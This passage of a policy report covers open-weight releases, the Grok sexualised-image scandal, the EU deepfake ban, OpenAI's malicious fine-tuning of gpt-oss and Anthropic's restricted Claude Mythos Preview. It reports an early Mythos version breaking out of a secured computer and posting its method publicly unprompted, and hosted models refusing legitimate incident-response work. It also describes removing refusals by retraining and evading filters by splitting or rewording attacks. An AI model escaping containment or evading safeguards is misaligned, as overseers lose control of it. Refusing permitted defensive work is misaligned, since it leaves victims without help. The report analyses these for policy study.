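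Neither study can show what would have happened if Stability AI had not released its model weights. Another developer might have published a similar model a few months later. The makers of Flux published one in 2024, and people adapted it in the same way. But the practice both studies describe depends on having the weights, because users of a hosted service need the provider's permission to train the model on a stranger's photographs, and the provider can observe what they do.

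### Grok in the winter of 2025–26

Grok is xAI's chatbot, and it is built into X. On 29 December 2025, X's users got a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. LexisNexis gives the examples "put her in a bikini" and "remove her clothes" as requests that Grok would follow to edit a picture of a real person. Grok also posted the results on X, where the woman in the photograph and everybody she knew could see them. OpenAI, by contrast, had been building filters against sexual requests since 2022.

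The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The newspaper estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women, and called the estimate conservative.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, made its own estimate for the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the centre classified a sample of 20,000 images, from a total of about 4.6 million, with the help of AI. It labelled 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. Almost 2 million of those showed women. The two estimates nearly agree on the number showing women, and most of the difference between the headline figures arises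 because the centre covered a longer period and included men and children.

The centre also estimated that Grok had made 23,000 sexualised images that appeared to show children. That figure is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample. If the sample was random, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, not counting any errors by the classifier.

"Sexualised" is also a broad word. The centre's definition covers sexual positions, visible bodily fluids, and revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reports that the centre did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, so it could not tell who had consented. Some of the 3 million images will show the users themselves or imaginary characters.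 Even if only one in ten showed a real person who had not agreed, that would be 300,000 images in eleven days.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that some pictures remained available at their direct URLs after X had removed the posts.

Governments reacted within days. Several countries banned Grok, beginning with Indonesia and Malaysia. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general opened investigations. EU officials began investigating X under data-protection law and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. On 9 January, xAI restricted the feature to paying users. This reduced the number of people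 who could misuse it but did not change what it would do. On 14 January, xAI added technical limits on edits that undress people.

Grok is a difficult case for anyone who judges a release only by its marginal risk. It produced around 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, even though a baseline that included Stable Diffusion would have put the marginal risk of its image feature close to zero. By December 2025, a person with a good graphics card and some patience had been able to make worse pictures at home for three years.

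Effort and audience explain the gap. Running Stable Diffusion takes hardware, installation and some practice, while on X a user typed one line under a photograph and the result appeared in front of strangers. Systems with the same capability can therefore differ greatly in how many people will use them to harm someone. Stability AI had set the effective threshold for determined users in 2022, and xAI set it for everyone else on 29 December, so xAI's restrictions in January could make a real difference even though the open models were as available as before.

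### The EU ban

European lawmakers already had a bill to which they could add a ban on sexual deepfakes. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The proposal contained no such ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). In mid-January, with the Grok scandal in the news, the European Parliament announced that it would push for one, Eunews reported. By March both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had added a version. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament who helped design the ban, said he wanted to tackle the technology "instead of reprimanding platforms", as quoted in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

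Since 2 December 2026, the resulting European Union law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has prohibited supplying or using AI systems that, without an identifiable person's explicit consent, make or alter realistic images, video or audio of that person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material.

Almost any capable image model could produce such pictures if its maker let it, so the law does not prohibit the capability itself. A company breaks the law if it supplies a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden material, such as a "nudification" app. It also breaks the law if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result of its system "without requiring significant technical modification" and it has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct misuse. The regulation's preamble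 lists measures that could count, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse.

This amounts to a legal minimum for the deployment threshold, limited to one kind of harm. It would have covered Grok's feature when it removed clothes altogether, but would have missed many of the images that caused the scandal, because the preamble excludes partly nude pictures in which no intimate parts are visible. Requests such as "put her in a bikini" mostly fall outside the ban, although the centre counted the resulting images as sexualised and the woman concerned may find them just as degrading. Other laws, such as those on data protection and harassment, may still apply.

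Breaches carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks a fine of at most €70,000, a modest deterrent for the kind of firm most likely to ignore the rule.

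### A server and a downloaded file

The ban constrains suppliers of hosted models most, because they can still act on misuse after release. The regulation's preamble sets higher expectations for suppliers that keep such control, and a regulator can check whether they used it. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems embedded in very large platforms, including Grok on X. The regulation also covers suppliers outside the EU if they serve people inside it, but collecting a fine from an anonymous operator abroad is harder. Entrevue's article describes services run by such operators as a challenge for the authorities.

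For open weights the answer depends on who did what:

| Situation | Does the EU ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A company offers an app for undressing people | Yes |
| A company offers a general image service with weak filters | Yes, until its safeguards are adequate |
| A developer publishes a new open-weight image model that makes such pictures as supplied | Probably, if it supplies a complete system; unclear for weights alone |
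| Someone adapts an open model to undress people and offers it as a finished tool | Yes |
| Someone shares only an add-on file for that purpose | Unclear |
| A private person uses weights downloaded in 2022, at home | No, but national criminal law may |

The uncertain rows come from the AI Act's distinction between a model and a system. A model is the trained component, while a system is something a person can use, such as a model with an interface. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for the Swedish internet-freedom group Femte juli, points out that the Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not protect banned systems. He finds it much less obvious that the ban covers distributing bare weights. The phrase about significant technical modification is also unclear. Retraining a model on pornography is presumably significant, and in that case the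 original developer is not responsible for the result. But deleting the line of code that runs a safety filter takes a minute, and a developer with no other safeguard would have trouble arguing that its protection was adequate. Under the regulation, the requirements on a supplier should take account of how it distributes the system, including through open-source release. It is not settled whether this makes the duty lighter for open-source suppliers or stricter before release.

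Model files already in circulation are the hardest case. The Act defines placing a system on the market as making it available there for the first time, so a ban on doing so from December 2026 does not easily apply to a model that Stability AI published in August 2022. Even a ruling against Stability AI would not delete the copies people have already downloaded.

Alexandersson writes that the ban also makes it illegal for private individuals to create such images. William Fry's lawyers disagree, citing a clause that exempts people using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. They conclude that private conduct remains mainly a matter for national criminal law. The lawyers' reading fits the text better, since the ban on use applies only to a "deployer", which the Act defines to exclude personal use. A man who uses Stable Diffusion at home to make sexual images of a colleague may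 be committing a crime in his own country, but the police would have to identify him to enforce the law.

The Commission has more leverage over how casual users find these tools. On the first day of the ban, it asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of nudification apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). If the apps become harder to find, people who would have typed a one-line request under a photograph may not bother to install one. Philipp Hacker, a professor of digital law at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue that the ban will make such content harder to produce, which he considers a worthwhile aim in itself. The Commission has also published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

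## Open weights and the shifting baseline for risk: OpenAI's gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, three years after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of text-only language models that anyone may download, alter and use commercially. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. On general tests, it came close to o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models. The smaller model needs 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI had taken almost nine months to publish the whole of GPT-2, but it released both gpt-oss models on the day it announced them.

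OpenAI accepted in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the models, that attackers could retrain them and that it could not recall them. It therefore asked whether an attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to the "High" level of OpenAI's safety policy in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both questions. The first concerns absolute risk, because the High level stays the same whatever other developers publish, and the second concerns marginal risk.

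### Attacking its own model

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the finished model refused harmful requests, but an attacker can retrain the model before using it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss as an attacker would, using OpenAI's own training software, and called the method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an adversary with machine-learning experts, strong infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a model of that quality from scratch.

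OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained it for harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they taught it to search the web while it reasoned and gave it specialist data. Early tests had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory procedures, so they used another OpenAI model, o3, to insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 hacking exercises like those in student competitions.

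The biology results came from four main tests:

| Test | Expert score for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on making a biological weapon | about 20% | above | about equal |
| Multiple-choice questions on knowledge that specialists seldom write down | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus answer | between the two | about equal to Kimi K2 |
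| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% for the median expert, 54% for the higher mark | below both | slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% for a strong expert | below | clearly above |

OpenAI used o3, a hosted model, as a ceiling because it had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and trailed it on the other three tests. In the model card, for which OpenAI tested the final version of gpt-oss, o3 led on the multiple-choice test as well. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests and found the fine-tuned model roughly level with o3 on average.

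In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The fine-tuned model scored three points below o3 on professional-level exercises, and no model broke into any of five simulated networks without hints. Most of the fine-tuned model's failures came from poor general skills. For example, it wasted time on slow commands or abandoned a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need about 367 attempts per exercise to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws in private, but might be noticed when attacking a live system.

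The experiments also cast doubt on data filtering, a safeguard that might survive retraining. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology-related sources. Yet gpt-oss did as well on biology tests as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains, but thought this might also mean an attacker would benefit little from putting the biology data back.

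### The comparison changed during the review

To answer the second question, OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored three to five points higher on average, even when DeepSeek's model could browse the web. Partway through the review, two more Chinese developers released strong open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added both to the comparison and found them capable enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art.

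Those releases did not change how dangerous gpt-oss was. If OpenAI had finished its review a few weeks earlier, it would have had to report that gpt-oss led the best open model by several points and argue that this was acceptable. It might well have done so, since gpt-oss had passed the first test. But the finding of near-zero marginal risk depended partly on what two rivals happened to publish that summer.

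The comparison erred on the side of caution in one respect. Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune the rival models, so they probably understated what an attacker could do with them and overstated how much gpt-oss added. Results on the unpublished laboratory protocols weaken the argument, however. The experts who wrote that test made sure that its answers were not online, and gpt-oss beat the other open models on it by a statistically significant margin, even before the malicious training. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that test scores don't measure how easy a model is to run or retrain. A model that runs on one processor could give a capability to more people than an equally able model that needs many.

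OpenAI said it emphasized marginal risk more than in its earlier releases because it could not intervene after publishing the weights. But being unable to correct a mistake seems a reason to demand more certainty about the total risk, rather than to rely more on a comparison with rivals.

Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's case. METR (2025) reviewed the methods under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six. But OpenAI limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The threat model also left out better-funded groups, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and publishes the result for others to use.

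METR's remaining complaint was that OpenAI did not disclose its High thresholds for biology or the reasoning behind them, though OpenAI said it had fixed them in advance. The comparison model, o3, was already close to High, having beaten the expert score in three of four earlier biology tests (all but ProtocolQA). Readers can see that gpt-oss stayed below o3 on most tests, but they cannot check how far o3 was from High. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that such tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

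### Ten small steps

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could make dangerous capabilities available to everyone without any single release being a clear jump. Suppose that without AI the chance of a serious biological attack in any year is 1%, and everyone agrees that more than 2% would be intolerable. Ten developers publish models one after another, each following a rule that seems strict: release a model only if it raises the chance by no more than a tenth of its level at the time.

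| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00% | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4th | 1.33% | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
| 7th | 1.77% | 1.95% | 10% | 95% |
| 8th | 1.95% | 2.14% | 10% | 114% |
| 10th | 2.36% | 2.59% | 10% | 159% |

The eighth release takes the chance past the limit. The rule would have stopped a single developer from going from 1% to 2.59% at once, because that increase is almost 16 times what the rule allows. Instead, ten developers each correctly report a small marginal risk.

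Measurement error can have the same effect without any rule that permits an increase. Suppose the best open model scores 30% on a test where experts score 54%, and the margin of error is four points. A new model scores 33%, which is within the margin, so its developer reports no advance. The next developer's model scores 36%, and that developer compares it with the one that scored 33%. If each release gains three points, the eighth matches the experts, although no developer has reported an advance.

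Defenders of the marginal measure reply that absolute risk is the wrong guide once substitutes exist. The eighth developer can't bring the chance of an attack back to 1%. By holding back, it can only keep the chance at 1.95% instead of 2.14% until someone else publishes a comparable model. If that takes four months, its restraint lowers the chance of an attack by about 0.06 percentage points in total, or roughly 1 in 1,500, while every legitimate user waits four months. A developer that refused to release would be taking responsibility for seven other companies' decisions. It could also fairly complain that a fixed limit rewards whoever released first.

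This reply is sound advice for one developer acting alone, but it fails as a policy for all ten because each can use it, and together they add 1.59 percentage points. It also depends on a forecast that someone else will publish anyway, as did the Brown group's case for publishing its copy of GPT-2. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one company's restraint can achieve. To judge whether the combined result is tolerable, a government or an industry body has to measure the total increase in risk from a fixed date.

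OpenAI's two questions together come close to such a policy, because its High level still measures risk against the tools of 2021. Below that level, the marginal comparison is an additional check. Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers of open models should consider both measures, and Anthropic requires approval for marginal-risk arguments. However, a fixed limit binds only the developers that adopt it.

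### Whom withholding delays

The example of the ten releases treats all potential users of a model alike, but whether a delay does any good also depends on who has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a laboratory that already has a system useful for both attack and defence. Potential users include sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals; defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software; and opportunistic attackers, who would misuse the system only if access were easy.

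If the laboratory restricts access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders look for substitutes. An adversary might steal the weights, buy access through intermediaries, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or use a foreign release. Many defenders lack these routes. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, *λ*_S for sophisticated adversaries and *λ*_D for defenders, so the average wait is 1/*λ*. His baseline rates are 0.95 and 0.70 per year, which give average waits of 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

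To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each spends with the capability, giving less weight to time further in the future. With a discount rate *ρ*, a group that finds substitutes at rate *λ* can expect a discounted access time of

*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

This quantity always rises with *λ*. Restriction therefore gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster (*λ*_S > *λ*_D). At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, a group with access from the first day gets 2.86 discounted years of access. Under restriction, adversaries get 2.09 and defenders 1.90, an advantage of about two months. This advantage is an average, and in 42% of cases a given defender still finds a substitute before a given adversary.

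The same assumptions show whom an immediate release would help most, judged one year later:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute after a year of restriction | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | close to 0% | close to 100 points |

The first two rows favour release, because it gives more new access to defenders than to the most capable adversaries. They don't settle the matter, partly because release also gives access to all the opportunistic attackers in the third row, who have almost no other way to get it. The harm they would do might exceed everything that defenders gain.

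The table assumes that a model is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. If it is more than about 1.3 times as useful for attack, release adds more capability to the sophisticated adversaries than to defenders after one year, even though the adversaries would have found substitutes sooner. Publishing weights may also do irreversible harm. Defenders benefit only if they turn access into protection, for instance by testing a software patch and persuading people to install it.

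Commey adds these considerations in a larger simulation that compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of inputs. Immediate open weights with default safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and immediate open weights with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. The results depend heavily on the input ranges. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of the combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them.

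All the inputs are assumptions, because nobody has measured how long sophisticated adversaries or defenders need to find a substitute, or how many opportunistic attackers a public release would create. Commey stresses that his percentages are not probabilities. The baseline of 1.05 against 1.43 years illustrates the condition but is not evidence that it holds. If defenders find substitutes faster, the result reverses. With an average wait of five years for adversaries and eight months for defenders, release would add almost four times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after a year.

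Under the model, a laboratory that wants to withhold should be able to identify the people it is delaying, and one that wants to publish to help defenders should be able to identify which defenders lack access now.

The model also includes safeguards that experts can remove. In the baseline, Commey assumes that default refusals deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make legitimate defensive work 13% less effective. OpenAI showed that a well-funded team could train the refusals out of gpt-oss, but refusals can still deter people who would never try to remove them.

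### How far open models trail

One way an adversary can obtain a capability is through a rival developer's open release. Defenders have equal access to that release, and its timing is easier to observe than that of a theft. Zhang cites a 2025 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the best open models lag the best closed ones by six months to a year. The most recent figures are for cybersecurity. According to Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight systems performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months in its tests between January and September 2025.

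AISI did not publish a breakdown by model for the 2025 figure, and its evidence on longer attacks comes from a handful of simulated networks. The lag is also measured from the closed model's release. If a developer withholds a finished model for six months, its rivals cannot use it or train on its answers during that time, so they may take longer to catch up.

Developers have continued to release strong open models. In December 2025, DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which scored above OpenAI's GPT-5 on many well-known reasoning tests, and in January 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which handles images as well as text and has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot offered hosted access immediately and published the weights on 27 July.

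Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few can run it. Moonshot recommends a cluster of at least 64 specialised processors, so in practice the release leaves a small hospital no better off, though the hospital can run gpt-oss-120b on one processor. A state agency or a large criminal group could rent the hardware Kimi K3 needs. Open release of this model may therefore help wealthy users much sooner than the people advocates of openness most want to reach, at least until someone makes a smaller version.

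Running costs vary as widely. AISI estimated the cost, at advertised prices, of a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The estimate was about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which are closed models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. These estimates cover only model use, and an attacker also needs skilled people and a way into the target.

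When a comparable open model follows in four to seven months, the arguments for and against withholding a model both weaken, because one company's restriction can neither do much harm to defenders nor protect the public for long. If Commey's rates described only private routes such as theft, and a comparable open model came out after six months, about 38% of sophisticated adversaries and 30% of defenders would have found a substitute by then. Restriction would have given those adversaries a lead of at most eight percentage points. The open release would end that lead for every defender able to run the model, and it would also end the protection against opportunistic attackers.

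### The case for publishing weights

In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models as the main cause. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands and the providers' safeguards treated it as an attack. The team completed the work by running GLM 5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive evidence from outside companies.

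The case shows how a safeguard against attackers can obstruct their victims. But it is a single incident, and Commey points out that nobody measured how often hosted models refuse such work or how much GLM 5.2 contributed. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready to run in-house for emergencies. Such a model need not be public, since a provider could supply a private copy or an emergency mode for identified responders.

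The broader claim is that many independent defenders, each familiar with different software, will find and fix flaws that one laboratory would miss. Zhang doubts that this will be enough. Defenders must guard every possible entry against attackers who need only one successful exploit, and they cannot yet trust AI tools enough to use them in the systems most likely to be targeted. He cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Both sides could be right about different software, since a well-funded project can get a patch installed within days of a flaw's discovery, but a neglected one may never do so.

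The research argument for open weights is stronger. A reasoning model writes out steps before it answers, and researchers study whether reading those steps can reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI had found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them, so it did not reward or punish gpt-oss for the content of its written reasoning. Outside researchers can now test ways to monitor this reasoning on a model they control, without asking OpenAI's permission.

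Gpt-oss also has room for improvement in neglected languages. On a general knowledge test, gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting answered 84.6% of questions correctly in French but only 62.4% in Yoruba. Yoruba speakers are free to train it further. In tests of realistic medical conversations it nearly matched o3, and OpenAI suggested open models could be especially useful in global health, where privacy and cost limit the use of hosted services.

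Open models often appeal to businesses because of cost and control. Meta said developers could run its open model Llama 3.1 405B on their own computers for about half the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o, without depending on one supplier's prices and decisions. Cheap open models also limit what the leading companies can charge. Meta acknowledged that it gains when many people build on its models.

The last argument concerns the power of the few companies that can run the strongest systems. They decide who gets access, can see what customers ask and can cut them off without warning. A United States national-security memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to make sure that no vendor can disable or materially change the AI systems their missions depend on. Most users lack the leverage to demand this of a supplier, so a downloaded copy is the only version they can have that nobody can withdraw.

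Companies have commercial reasons for both positions. A company that sells access profits from restriction whether or not it makes anyone safer, while one that gives weights away may win users and undercut a rival's product even as misuse harms other people. Commey concludes that a laboratory's own preference is a poor guide to what is best for the public, and recommends that release reviews count the company's gains separately from the safety benefits it claims.

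## Claude Mythos Preview: how long one company's restriction lasted

OpenAI published gpt-oss after concluding that the model added little to what attackers already had. Eight months later, Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and made available only to about 50 organisations that look after important software. Nine weeks later, it released a model of the same class to the general public, with the hacking skills blocked. By then OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which matched an early version of Mythos Preview in one government test.

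### Why Anthropic held the model back

To break into a computer system, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software (a vulnerability) and write code that takes advantage of it (an exploit). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on tests and risks published with the model, describes Mythos Preview as able to do both by itself against major operating systems and web browsers, using flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Anthropic expected broad access to help attackers as much as defenders.

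The exploits worried Anthropic more than the flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explained that Mythos Preview could turn a flaw into an exploit and then combine several exploits into a complete attack. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a later test on the same version of Firefox, Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful flaws and exploited four of them, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so it doesn't show that Mythos Preview could have attacked an ordinary Firefox user.

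For cybersecurity, at least, Anthropic was stricter in practice than its written safety policy required. The company rated the catastrophic risks that the policy covers as low, and it noted that its decision to restrict Mythos Preview did not come from the policy.

The restriction applied only to outsiders. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review, and some of the worst behaviour came from early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff. It found no behaviour that severe in the final version.

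### Who got access and what they did with it

The launch partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme, were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic said it had also admitted over 40 other organisations (*Project Glasswing*). Google builds competing AI models, so the restriction did not keep Mythos Preview from every rival. AWS also offered the model to an approved list of customers, giving priority to companies on which the internet depends and to maintainers of open-source software (*Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026).

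Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic priced it at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, and promised up to $100 million in free use. Its automatic monitors looked for three kinds of activity: work that is almost always harmful, such as writing computer worms; work that is often legitimate but dangerous in the wrong hands, such as developing exploits; and routine searches for flaws. The monitors did not block anything, because the partners needed to do much of this work. For a general release, Anthropic planned to block the first kind and most of the second.

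By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

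Fixing flaws in open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview marked 6,202 flaws as serious. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not write patches fast enough. The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number "weird" and objected that Anthropic wanted the public to trust its figures without the details.

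Part of the explanation is that the report appeared 45 days after the launch, while the industry customarily gives software makers 90 days before publishing a flaw. Anthropic also withheld most of the details because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. But Schneier's complaint still matters for judging the restriction, because a head start protects people only once they have installed the patches.

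It is also unclear how much of the work needed Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations, which were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise might be due to a better model or to the sudden supply of money for searching. The maintainers of curl, heavily checked data-transfer software, had already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did much better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that older models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advantages were fewer false alarms and much better exploits.

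### The 32-step attack

AISI, the British government's testing body, built a harder test than a search for single flaws. In "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps in a simulated company network, from exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. A model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5. The table also includes "Cooling Tower", AISI's other simulated network, which represents an industrial site.

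| Model | Reported | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April | 3 of 10 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | none |

GPT-5.5 therefore equalled the early Mythos Preview on the first network within weeks of its announcement. But Epoch AI points out that Project Glasswing's partners had the stronger version from 7 April, so GPT-5.5 had only matched a weaker model than the one they were using. The newer Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, six successes against three, is also uncertain because each model had only ten attempts. If the two were equally able, a gap at least that large would still appear in about 37% of such comparisons.

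Other tests support the result from the second network. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about building exploits, into one index. The partners' version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 on that index (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (1 to 5 months). By these figures, GPT-5.5 was nearly comparable to Mythos Preview at finding flaws, where older models were already strong, but probably not at building exploits, which had worried Anthropic most.

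These results don't show what a subscriber could do with a public product. AISI told the models to attack and started them inside the network. Nobody defended the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

A public product also comes with its provider's safeguards. A 32-step attack gives the filters many chances to detect it, and a refusal at a critical step may end the attempt. But an attacker may divide the work into harmless-looking pieces or find wording that gets past the filters. A score for the model alone is little help in estimating how often the safeguards would stop an attack.

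### One model, two kinds of access

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the programme. The company expected many rivals to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those rivals might release them without safeguards. It also wrote that it had not built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that had.

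A week later, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards against hacking infrastructure and against sensitive questions about biology (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Vetted users got Claude Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic may have finished work that was nearly complete on 2 June, when it said that safeguards were hard to make both strong and precise because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. But a filter can be strong without being precise if it also blocks legitimate security work, and Anthropic had another product, Mythos 5, for the people doing that work.

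The timing is also consistent with competitive pressure, since GPT-5.5 was already out and Anthropic expected more rivals to follow. Anthropic did not cite competition as a reason in its statements from these weeks, though it would have had little cause to.

The main releases of the year were these:

| Date in 2026 | System | Access and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | about 50 organisations, monitored but not blocked |
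| by May | GPT-5.5 | launched by OpenAI, which also tested a separate version called GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | general public, with cyber and biology safeguards |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | existing Mythos users, with some safeguards lifted |
| from 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | selected organisations, then paying customers; full cyber abilities for a small group |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | restricted at first |
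| by mid-November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Fable with safeguards; Mythos for vetted organisations |

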